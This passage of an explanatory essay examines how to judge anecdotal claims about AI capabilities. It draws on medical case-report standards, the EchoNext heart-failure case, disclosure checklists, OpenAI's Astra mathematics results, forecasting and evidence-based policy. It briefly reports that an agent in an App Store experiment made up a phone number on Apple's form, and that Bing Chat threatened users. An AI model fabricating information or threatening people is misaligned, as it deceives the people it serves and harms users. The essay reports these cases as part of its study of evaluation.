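Vandenbroucke cites the 35 out of 47, or 74%, and calls the record "amazingly good". Venning was more cautious about the same data. Only 37% of the reports that needed checking had been confirmed, and Venning thought regulators should not act on such reports alone. The 74% also depends partly on Venning's own judgment, since 28 of the 35 were accepted on the strength of the original report. Editors of leading journals had also accepted all 47 for publication, a check that a post about a chatbot does not have to pass.

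An unconfirmed reaction may still be real. Eight of the 12 unconfirmed reports concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, which might occur too seldom for anyone to have reported a second case. The other four concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill. More reports could not settle whether the pill was the cause, because many women lose hair without taking it. Stories about people who recovered from a common complaint after following a chatbot's advice have the same weakness, however many there are.

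Medicine can take a long time to check an anecdote. One of the 1963 reports suggested that the pill could cause heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to confirm it, and general acceptance took 13. Vandenbroucke describes a doubtful link that lasted more than a century. In 1888 a doctor reported aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells, in a pregnant woman, and pregnancy stayed on the list of possible causes. Vandenbroucke and colleagues questioned the link partly because so many women had been pregnant since 1888 that there should have been far more cases if pregnancy caused the disease.

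Many suspicions never get a proper test. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* followed up 56 suspected reactions that researchers had identified in databases of reported side effects, and found no study confirming any of them. One had a later study that found no link. The other 55 remained unresolved, and a reader of one of the original papers would have no way to know that.

### When one case is enough

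Some treatments, such as stitches for a large wound, work so dramatically that doctors accept them without a randomised trial. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues tried to define such cases by comparing the change after treatment (the signal) with the changes that would happen anyway (the noise).

Their smallest example is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead came out. Suppose the bead had been stuck for two hours and the kiss took ten seconds. Two hours contain 720 periods of ten seconds, in none of which the bead moved. To avoid dividing by zero, Glasziou and colleagues count half a removal in that time, which gives

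rate ratio = rate with treatment / rate without treatment = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

If the kiss did nothing and the bead happened to fall out at some point, the chance that it would fall out in those ten seconds was 1 in 720.

That calculation covers one attempt. If 1,000 families each tried a useless trick for ten seconds, and every bead was going to fall out at a random moment within two hours, the chance that at least one trick would seem to work would be 1 − (719/720)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 75%. Glasziou and colleagues warn that people are more likely to report successes than failures, so they looked for a series of cases. They found one with 15 successes in 19 children and considered it enough to recommend the kiss.

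One rule of thumb is that an effect is probably real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is below 1%. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but simulations had suggested that hidden differences between groups rarely explain ratios beyond 5 to 10. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, is less strict. According to *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, it raises the rating of a rigorous non-randomised study by one level for a twofold effect and by two levels for a fivefold effect. Relying on small ratios can be dangerous, as when non-randomised studies with relative risks of only about 2 misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy.

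The rule works best when the condition is stable. A birthmark that has not changed in ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment has a rate ratio of 80. Migraines come and go on their own, so one good month after a new pill proves little.

An open mathematical problem is more like the bead, because it doesn't get solved on its own, while programming work is more like migraine, because some tasks take far longer than others for reasons unrelated to AI.

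Most comparisons between AI and people yield ratios well below 10. DeepRare was 1.2 times as accurate as the physicians it competed with, so the result depends on how fair the test was. By contrast, Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox attacks, while the earlier model produced 2. Even if Mythos Preview had made five times as many attempts, its success rate would have been about 18 times as high.

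A large ratio is not useful evidence if the two sides did different work, as Dogan's team and Claude Code did. The bead example avoids this problem because the same bead was in the same nostril before and after.

### Anecdotes that carry their own proof

Aronson and Hauben describe cases that prove what caused a harm without any comparison. In some, doctors find the drug in the damage, as when a kidney stone consists almost entirely of a medicine. In others, the injury is exactly where the drug touched the body, or a test on the patient reproduces the reaction. A patient may also be infected with the same microbe that was in a vaccine.

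Someone has to check that the drug caused the harm and was not just present. A kidney stone containing a small amount of a drug may have formed for another reason and picked up the drug later. Even a definitive case does not show how large the risk is, and Aronson and Hauben say that researchers still need other data to estimate it.

AI also has definitive anecdotes. When Lean verifies a proof, or developers crash OpenBSD with an input that a model supplied, the result does not depend on anyone's memory or on a comparison group. These cases prove that the output is correct, but a person may have supplied the main idea while the model was merely present, like the drug in the kidney stone. Only a record of the prompts can rule that out.

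### Two checklists for case reports

In 2013 a group of medical researchers and editors published the CARE (case report) guidelines, a 13-item checklist. It covers the article's title, key words, abstract and introduction, followed by the patient's background, examination findings, a timeline, tests and diagnostic reasoning, treatment, and what happened afterwards. It also includes a discussion of the case and the report's limitations, the patient's own perspective, and informed consent.

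A report can meet all 13 and still describe a misleading case. Hassan Murad and colleagues published a tool for judging that in 2018. Its eight questions fall into four groups:

- **Selection:** whether the patient represents everyone the doctors saw, or whether they may have left out similar patients.
- **Ascertainment:** whether they properly established both the exposure, such as taking a drug, and the outcome.
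- **Causality:** whether they ruled out other explanations, whether the effect returned on a second exposure, whether it grew with the dose, and whether they followed the patient for long enough.
- **Reporting:** whether other doctors have enough detail to apply the case to their own patients.

The questions about dose and second exposure matter mainly for drug reactions. The one about selection matters for almost any story about AI.

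### The heart that looked like asthma

In February 2025, Louie Quiros, a 45-year-old security guard and caregiver, went to an emergency room in Queens, New York, after four days of worsening breathlessness. He had recently been near wildfire smoke. According to *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*, an account of the case by the hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian, his heart was beating fast, his chest X-ray was normal, and a blood test showed a mildly raised marker of heart injury. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, was abnormal. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home after he improved.

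The hospital was also testing EchoNext, an AI program that checks ECGs for signs of structural heart disease, meaning damage to the heart's muscle or valves. Doctors normally diagnose this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound that takes longer and costs more. EchoNext flagged Quiros as high risk. A week later, a scan showed that his heart was pumping out only 10% of its blood with each beat. He had a rare genetic variant linked to sudden death, and he received a heart transplant about six months after the diagnosis.

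Hartman and colleagues published the case in *Nature Medicine* on 22 June 2026. Kolata (2026) told the story in *The New York Times* the same day, in *Doctors thought it was asthma. A.I. flagged a serious heart problem*, and opened by saying that AI had most likely saved the patient's life.

The physician Vinay Prasad, who believes AI already diagnoses more accurately than many doctors, attacked both articles. In *AI will beat your doctor*, he objected that Hartman and colleagues had neither named the raised blood marker nor given its value. He could examine the echocardiogram but not the X-ray. He also considered the ECG clearly abnormal, and argued that any 45-year-old smoker with breathlessness, a raised heart marker and an abnormal ECG needs a full cardiac work-up, including an echocardiogram. On this view, EchoNext had only done better than poor care.

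The report plainly fails CARE's item on tests because it omits the value. *Nature Medicine* ran it as correspondence, a short format, but a laboratory result takes up little space. Accounts of the symptoms also differ. Quiros told Kolata that he had been coughing up blood, while the hospital describes a productive cough, one that brings up mucus. The difference matters for judging whether his doctors should have suspected more than asthma. Prasad suspected that the notes had left out signs of heart failure, such as swollen legs, but he had no evidence.

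Murad's four groups of questions give a mixed result:

| Group | Applied to Quiros's case |
|---|---|
| Selection | Weak. He was one of a very large number of patients whose ECGs the program read, and the outcome made his case worth publishing. |
| Ascertainment | Strong. The program flagged his ECG, and a scan confirmed severe heart failure. |
| Causality | Mixed. The alert led to the scan, but a fuller examination on the first visit might have done so too. |
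| Reporting | Incomplete, because the blood result is missing. |

Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led EchoNext's development, had already answered part of Prasad's objection in Kolata's article. He said that many ECGs are abnormal and that scanning everyone with an abnormal result would probably "bankrupt health care". He added that it would be shocking to infer such severe heart failure from the ECG of an otherwise healthy 45-year-old with mild breathlessness. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, conceded that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have ordered the scan, but said that such ECGs are easy to overlook in a busy emergency room.

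Elias's answer does not fully address the criticism, because Prasad's case for a scan rested on the smoking and the blood test as well as the ECG. Other doctors may disagree with Prasad about how obvious the danger was. In *AI Caught The Heart Failure Nobody Saw*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, emergency physician Laura Hagopian said that breathlessness after smoke exposure that improves with asthma treatment doesn't "scream heart disease". Prasad also knew the diagnosis when he looked at the ECG. In a fair test, emergency doctors would see Quiros's full record mixed in with those of similar patients with healthy hearts, and choose whom to send for a scan.

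Mehran's concession weakens Elias's claim that EchoNext can diagnose conditions "that the human eye can't". If a cardiologist would have ordered a scan after seeing this ECG, the case is evidence that AI can catch what a busy department misses, which is a smaller claim but perhaps a more useful one.

### The numbers behind the story

NewYork-Presbyterian has much better evidence for EchoNext than Quiros's story. Researchers ran the program on nearly 85,000 patients who were having ECGs and had never had an echocardiogram. It flagged about 9%, or roughly 7,600 people. About 3,800 of them went on to have an echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of those, around 2,800 people, had structural heart disease, roughly double the usual yield.

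These figures address Elias's worry about cost far better than the single case does, since about three in four scans found something. But the flagged patients who were never scanned may have been healthier than those who were, and the figures do not show how many people with heart disease the program failed to flag. In a separate comparison of ECG readings, the hospital reports that EchoNext identified 77% of structural heart disease, against 64% for cardiologists working alone and 69% for cardiologists with AI help. The cardiologists' score suggests that such disease is often hard to see on an ECG, though it doesn't show how hard it was to see on the ECG in this case.

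A tool can also detect more disease without helping more patients. SAGE, the trial that included Quiros, is meant to test whether screening ECGs with AI in emergency departments improves both detection and care. An earlier trial of a similar Mayo Clinic tool called EAGLE, described by Mayo Clinic Platform, divided more than 22,000 patients into groups with and without the AI.

A case report is most useful when it describes something new, and here the novelty was limited. Elias's company, Pathway Labs, presented the case as the first heart transplant attributable to disease detection by AI, according to Medical Economics. But *Artificial Intelligence Assists in the Early Identification of Cardiac Amyloidosis* (Kenyon, Pereyra Pietri et al., 2024) had already described a 69-year-old woman whose doctors suspected a rare heart disease partly because an AI tool had flagged her ECG. A biopsy confirmed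 the disease. The transplant was new in Quiros's case, but it is evidence of how ill he was, not of how good the program is. Pathway Labs sells EchoNext, and NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in the company, so both had reason to publicise the case.

### Where AI cases differ from patients

Venning thought the best evidence that a drug caused a reaction was the reaction returning on a second dose. Doctors often cannot ethically give that dose. AI researchers can repeat most cases easily, provided they keep the original input and don't add what they have learned since. EchoNext could analyse Quiros's ECG again, along with ECGs from 1,000 people his age with healthy hearts. But nobody can repeat his care without the alert to see what would have happened. Rerunning the program can test whether it recognises his disease, but not whether it saved his life.

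Drugs stay the same, so the 1963 report about the pill was still relevant to doctors when researchers confirmed the danger of heart attacks in 1970. Eighteen years of follow-up would be useless for a chatbot, because its developer will have replaced it many times by then. If the company has withdrawn the old model, no one can repeat the case, even with a careful record of the prompt. AI case reports therefore need checking within weeks.

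Medical case reports, like published chatbot successes, are selected from many cases. Millions of people take the same drugs, and doctors write up only the few who have a striking reaction, which is why the reports of hair loss on the pill were weak. Chatbot successes can also be selected in a way that case reports cannot, because a user can ask the same question twenty times and publish the best answer, while a doctor cannot treat a patient twenty times over.

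Medicine deals with this problem by looking at where the cases came from. Vandenbroucke describes a "rule of four" from research on workplace poisons. Doctors can discover such a hazard unaided only if one doctor or agency sees about four cases within a short time and the exposure makes the disease at least four times as likely. Cases that meet those conditions have a fair chance of pointing to a real cause. Likewise, if a chatbot correctly diagnosed rare diseases in four of one clinic's last 20 patients, that would be strong evidence that it can help that clinic, but four correct diagnoses collected from everyone who posts on the internet would be very weak evidence.

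## Standards for stating a capability claim

A clinic can count its own last 20 patients, but readers of an AI announcement have to rely on its writer for the count. Researchers have published rules for what such announcements should disclose, though each set covers only some kinds of test. The three-level standard in this table combines published proposals with lessons from the disputes over Erdős's problems, software flaws and programmers' speed, and nobody has yet tried it out as a whole.

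| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Existence: a system has done this at least once | A result that others can check, the exact prompt and model version, and a search for earlier solutions |
| Rate: a system succeeds this often | Tasks fixed in advance, a report on every attempt, a stated budget and a grading rule |
| Comparative: a system does better than something else | A rate for each side, with the same tasks, tools and budget |

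Someone who cannot meet the requirements for a rate or a comparison can usually still make an existence claim.

### Why each level asks for what it does

When someone claims that a model has done something at least once, it matters most that others can check the result. Strangers can verify a Lean proof, or an input that crashes a computer, without trusting the person who announced it. The prompt shows how much that person contributed, and the model version lets others repeat the attempt. A search for earlier solutions is necessary only if the claim is that nobody had solved the problem before, and the claimant should say who searched and where.

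For a rate claim, fixing the tasks in advance stops people from choosing them by their results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the results. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for Registered Reports, so selective publication may not explain the whole gap.

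The budget can also change a success rate. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran FrontierMath Erdős, OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so their software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra could therefore spend up to $572 on a problem instead of the intended $300, and it solved three problems. One was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". That solution cost $405 at the correct prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it, and the score fell from 3 of 68 to 2 of 68. The solution is still correct, so it supports an existence claim, and a more striking one than either of the two that counted.

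Claims that one method beats another often fail because the competing method was weak. Lee cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions. Sometimes the two sides cannot use the same tools, as when a doctor can examine a patient and a model cannot. Whoever makes the claim should then state the difference so that readers can judge the result.

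### Checklists for reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers more than human baselines. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria in six groups. Under these criteria, AI developers should explain how they built and graded a test, which version of the model they used, how they tried to get its best performance, and what result would have proved their conclusion wrong. The criteria measure how well developers report a test, not how good the test is.

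*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* scored reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against 23 of these criteria. At least one report fully met eight of them, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and saying what would disprove the conclusion. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed, so the scores are a baseline and don't measure whether the companies follow it now.

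Leaving out a detail about grading can make a model look worse as well as better. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, when the models had to pick one correct answer. The organisation that created the test recommends a harder version in which a model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

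Medicine has used such checklists for longer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites CONSORT, the checklist for reporting randomised trials, as one precedent. Since 2025 medicine has had the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it identify the model and describe their prompts and how they put questions to it. With those details, a reader can tell whether a chatbot received a patient's own words or a doctor's summary. As with the CARE checklist for case reports, a study can comply with CHART and still be a poor test.

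### One case, studied closely

Measuring a rate is slow when each attempt takes days. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for also studying a few long, realistic tasks in detail, with people stepping in when something unrelated to the test gets in the way. In their first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

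People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details the researchers had given it. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

The researchers also found a problem in the agent's logs that wasn't visible from the outcome. The agent had made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and Apple approved it anyway, so its approval was a weak check on quality.

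Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators define the capability they are testing, record every human intervention, publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, do a practice run and report the cost. Almost every earlier study of this kind that they reviewed lacked at least one of a clear definition, a record of interventions, public logs or a full account of cost. The lack of a clear definition helps explain why people disagreed about the C compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer, that Anthropic's agents wrote for about $20,000. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the program with what a good compiler engineer would produce.

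A success on a task chosen beforehand is much stronger evidence than one selected afterward from many results, provided the researchers would also have published a failure. Alone, it supports only the claim that the system can succeed at the task. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such tests cannot reliably rank models, and that one success under the best conditions may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

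Failures in small studies need the same caution. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot have memorised an unpublished answer, and the graders know the subject well. But they also know the answer they reached, so hindsight could make them too harsh. For two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the graders rejected the agents' work.

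The researchers titled their essay about the study *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two failures are too few to support that claim. An agent that succeeded 77% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The essay's account of how the agents failed is better evidence, since they ignored explicit instructions about paper length and how long to spend exploring. The paper's subtitle describes the study more accurately, as early evidence from two case studies.

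### A disclosure list

This list gives the details that readers most often lack. Five of the items are based at least partly on published work, and the other three are additions.

| Disclosure | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The number of tries and tasks, including failures and abandoned runs | Tao; Adamczewski and Bloom |
| Total cost | The cost of all attempts, not only the successful ones | Tao; Kapoor and colleagues |
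| Human help | Prompts, hints, corrections, and any choosing among outputs | Tao; Kapoor and colleagues |
| Knowledge of the answer | Whether the person who wrote the prompt knew the answer | Addition |
| Negative cases | How many cases with nothing to find the system also received, and how many false alarms it raised | Addition |
| Grading | Who graded the answers, and whether they knew which system or person had written them | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with blind grading added |
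| Financial interest | Whether the claimant sells the system, a rival or a related product | Medical journals' rules on conflicts of interest |
| Retest date | When readers should stop relying on the result | Addition |

The retest date is mainly for rates, comparisons and claims that AI cannot do something. A correct proof stays correct, but it soon stops showing the limit of what AI can do. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September that model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. A claim about which open problems AI could not solve that summer would have needed a retest date only weeks away.

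### Proving a result existed without publishing it

Claimants sometimes have good reasons to delay publication. Anthropic could not describe thousands of unrepaired software flaws without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic commitments, short codes that can later prove somebody had a particular document on a particular date.

The codes come from a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string. The claimant posts the string where others can see the date, and releases the file later. Anyone can then run the same hash function on the file. If the result matches the posted string, the file existed in exactly that form when the string was posted.

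Anthropic used SHA-3, a standard hash function. One of the strings in its post has 56 characters, each with 16 possible values, so there are 16⁵⁶, or about 3 × 10⁶⁷, possible strings. To cheat, someone would need two different files that produce the same string, so they could decide later which to reveal. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 16²⁸, or 5 × 10³³, attempts. If a file is very short, outsiders could hash their guesses and see which one matches, so it needs random text added before hashing.

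A commitment proves only that the file existed when its hash was posted. It does not show whether the file is correct, whether a person or a model did the work, or how many other commitments the claimant made. Someone who wanted to look like a brilliant forecaster could write out all 1,024 possible combinations of answers for ten yes-or-no events, post a hash of each one from a different account, and later reveal only the one that came true.

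Claimants can prevent this suspicion by listing all their commitments in one place and promising to reveal the contents of every one by a deadline. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected developers. Outsiders would need the date of each report to tell whether the company had kept that promise.

Commitments could also protect the denominator, the number of problems attempted. Before a model starts work, its developer could publish a hash of the full list of problems the model will attempt, then release the list with the results. Competitors would learn nothing in advance, and the developer could not quietly drop the failures. This is a suggestion, not an established practice.

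### OpenAI's ten results

The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 came from an internal version of its Astra model. They included the non-sofic group, a disproof of Connes's 1980 rigidity conjecture, and a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture.

The existence claim meets the standard. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI released Lean proofs of all ten results with no step left unproved. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem, so specialists also had to read the results, which they did within days. Bloom called the results "big news", and Adamczewski and Bloom later counted the solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 183, both among the ten, as a watershed for AI in mathematics.

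The announcement only partly met two requirements for an existence claim. It did not include the prompts or identify the exact version of the model. A prompt could have pointed the model to a useful paper, and without the prompts, readers have to rely on OpenAI's statement that the mathematical arguments came from its system. But nobody is known to have had these proofs beforehand, so a prompt is unlikely to have supplied them.

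The search for earlier work was also incomplete, since OpenAI had not properly cited recent papers that Scientific American reported were behind two of the results. The results were still new because those papers did not contain the solutions. But the papers contradicted OpenAI's statement that a decade had passed without progress, which was a comparative claim about how little mathematicians had achieved. In the amended version reposted by Human Progress, each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

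The disclosure list shows why the announcement supports no rate.

| Disclosure | OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Not stated |
| Total cost | About $2,000 for finding the ten solutions, with no figure for failed attempts |
| Human help | People prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Knowledge of the answer | The problems were open, so nobody was known to have the answers |
| Negative cases | Unnecessary, because Lean rejects an invalid proof |
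| Grading | Lean |
| Financial interest | Astra was OpenAI's next major product |
| Retest date | None |

The $2,000 covers all ten solutions, or about $200 each, though Willison and others took it to be the cost of each one. Willison was still right to complain that the failures were missing. In Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that the company had also tried other major problems without success, and had spent little on each.

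Without a count of attempts, the success rate could be almost anything. If the model tried 20 problems, it solved at least half of them. If it tried 1,000, it solved at least 1%, and if each failure also cost $200, OpenAI spent $20,000 for each result it published. These rates are minimums because OpenAI described its list of ten solutions as a selection, so the model may have solved more.

In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI had already described running an internal model on all ten problems that the First Proof organisers had chosen. A report on a fixed list like this can support an estimate of the model's success rate, though ten problems give only a rough one.

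At the strength its evidence allows, the August claim would read:

> An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model has proved ten new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some settle a problem and others make progress on one. Lean has checked all the proofs, and people helped write them up. At least two of the results use ideas from recent papers by other mathematicians. Finding the ten results cost about $2,000 in computing. The model also failed on other major problems, and OpenAI has not said how many.

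That is still an extraordinary achievement. Some of the criticism also went further than the evidence. Scientific American attributed the results to the model's patience in assembling known pieces rather than to an ability to make a profound intellectual leap. Experts can judge whether a particular proof contains a new idea, but a few proofs cannot show what the model is unable to do.

### Whether the rules are too slow

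AI developers can object that their models go out of date before careful reporting is finished. FrontierMath Erdős went out of date in less than two months, and a randomised trial can take longer than that.

Most of the standard's requirements limit what people claim and would not delay publication. OpenAI could have published the August proofs on the same day with a more modest description, and a company is well placed to count the attempts it runs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that a shared checklist makes reporting faster because staff with commercial deadlines no longer have to decide what to include. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

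The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information that experts need to evaluate them. After OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, they created an independent group instead and invited others to join. The nine unpaid members of this Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked other mathematicians how companies should release results, received more than 600 replies, and published recommendations on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

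One week later, OpenAI released its October results, this time with the number of problems attempted, and said it had drawn on the group's recommendations. But it did not follow AGMAI's request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use, saying it was important to continue. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

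AGMAI also wants people to understand the proofs, which takes longer than counting attempts. Mathematicians traditionally expect anyone who publishes a paper to understand its argument and take responsibility for it. A company could disclose everything on the list and still publish a proof that nobody understands.

When there isn't enough time for fair comparisons and blind grading, the claimant can publish an existence claim and say that nobody has yet tested the comparison. That is enough for an urgent warning about something dangerous that a model has done. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to withhold details that could help an attacker, provided an independent body sees them and confirms this in the report.

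Patients posting about a chatbot will not fill in eight disclosures, but they can add a sentence such as "I asked it six times, and I already had the diagnosis", which would give readers two of the facts they most need.

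## Using capability claims in forecasts and policy

Forecasters often have to put a probability on a capability claim, and policymakers often have to decide whether it justifies a rule, before anyone has supplied the missing details.

### The first success and the hundredth

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will solve most problems of some hard kind within three years. In January the forecaster writes down one such problem and waits until June. If AI is on course to do this, the forecaster thinks it has a 60% chance of solving the problem by then. If it is not, the chance is 3%, because the problem might turn out to be easy.

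In June, somebody announces a verified solution. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20, so the odds go from 1:9 to 20:9, and the forecast rises from 10% to 69%. If June had passed without a solution, the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.97 = 0.41, and the forecast would have fallen to about 4%. A failure would also have counted as evidence because the problem was named beforehand.

A year later, the forecaster reads a hundredth story about AI solving such a problem. Thousands of people are now trying, so the chance of another success is perhaps 95% if AI is on course and 90% if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 1.06, which would move a forecast from 69% to 70%. Someone who gave every story as much weight as the first would reach 98% after the second and 99.9% after the third. A later story can still matter if it contains something new, such as a much harder problem, a far lower cost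 or a count of the attempts.

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as one of the million-dollar prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Anyone who had agreed with the survey should have changed their forecasts about AI in mathematics a great deal, but their forecasts about unemployment much less, because the proof was almost as likely whether AI soon replaces few workers or many.

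### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

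| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics with known answers, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
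| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were above average, so most people underestimated the results by more. But his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

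Todd erred partly by discounting early evidence. In early 2025 there were signs that progress had sped up the year before, but nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and so gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

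Todd also misread low scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial. Five doublings would take a score from 2% to 64%, while five gains of two points would take it only to 12%. A model that scores 4% on a test may therefore be close to passing it.

Todd explains only his own mistakes, and the superforecasters may have erred for other reasons, such as paying less attention to AI. Splitting the difference between two trends was reasonable, since many apparent accelerations fade. The warning sign is a run of errors in the same direction. In the example above, the forecaster had an 8.7% chance of moving to 69% and a 91.3% chance of moving to about 4%, and the weighted average of these is the original 10%. Good forecasters should expect their upward and downward revisions to balance, counting both likelihood and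 size. Someone who raises a forecast after nearly every AI announcement should have started higher.

### What a written forecast can prove

Todd's 7% forecast is on record, so hindsight bias cannot change it to 30%. The event happened, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.93², or 0.86, which is very poor. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 7% chance do happen, but a long list of scored forecasts shows whether they happen about 7% of the time.

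Vague predictions are harder to score. In a March 2025 article, Todd also described where current trends would lead by the end of 2026. He later judged that about three of those projections were on track and three or four were too slow, but another reader might have counted differently. Written records also preserve dismissals. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

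Even when forecasts are graded honestly, the score depends on which ones were checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By mid-August, five of its 12 predictions had been settled, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions get attention partly because they are bold, so this list was likely to make forecasters look too optimistic. Todd, by contrast, relied heavily on test scores and revenue, which grew unusually fast.

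A forecast can also overestimate the pace of progress and still be more accurate than most. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an AI takeoff within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

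The best protection against these distortions is to set the questions in advance and ask everyone the same ones, so that no one can later pick questions that favor one side. The forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025 does this.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Laws are harder to revise than forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

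Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools, and to develop a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions in society.

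This position is strongest when a rule is expensive and the evidence is anecdotal. A single alarming output from a chatbot can be as unrepresentative as a single diagnosis, and legislators who respond to it may ban something useful. A blueprint agreed in advance would also work like a written forecast, because officials would have to say beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is itself biased. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation,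 and that five of the 17 people who wrote the Bommasani article had ties to companies that the article did not disclose.

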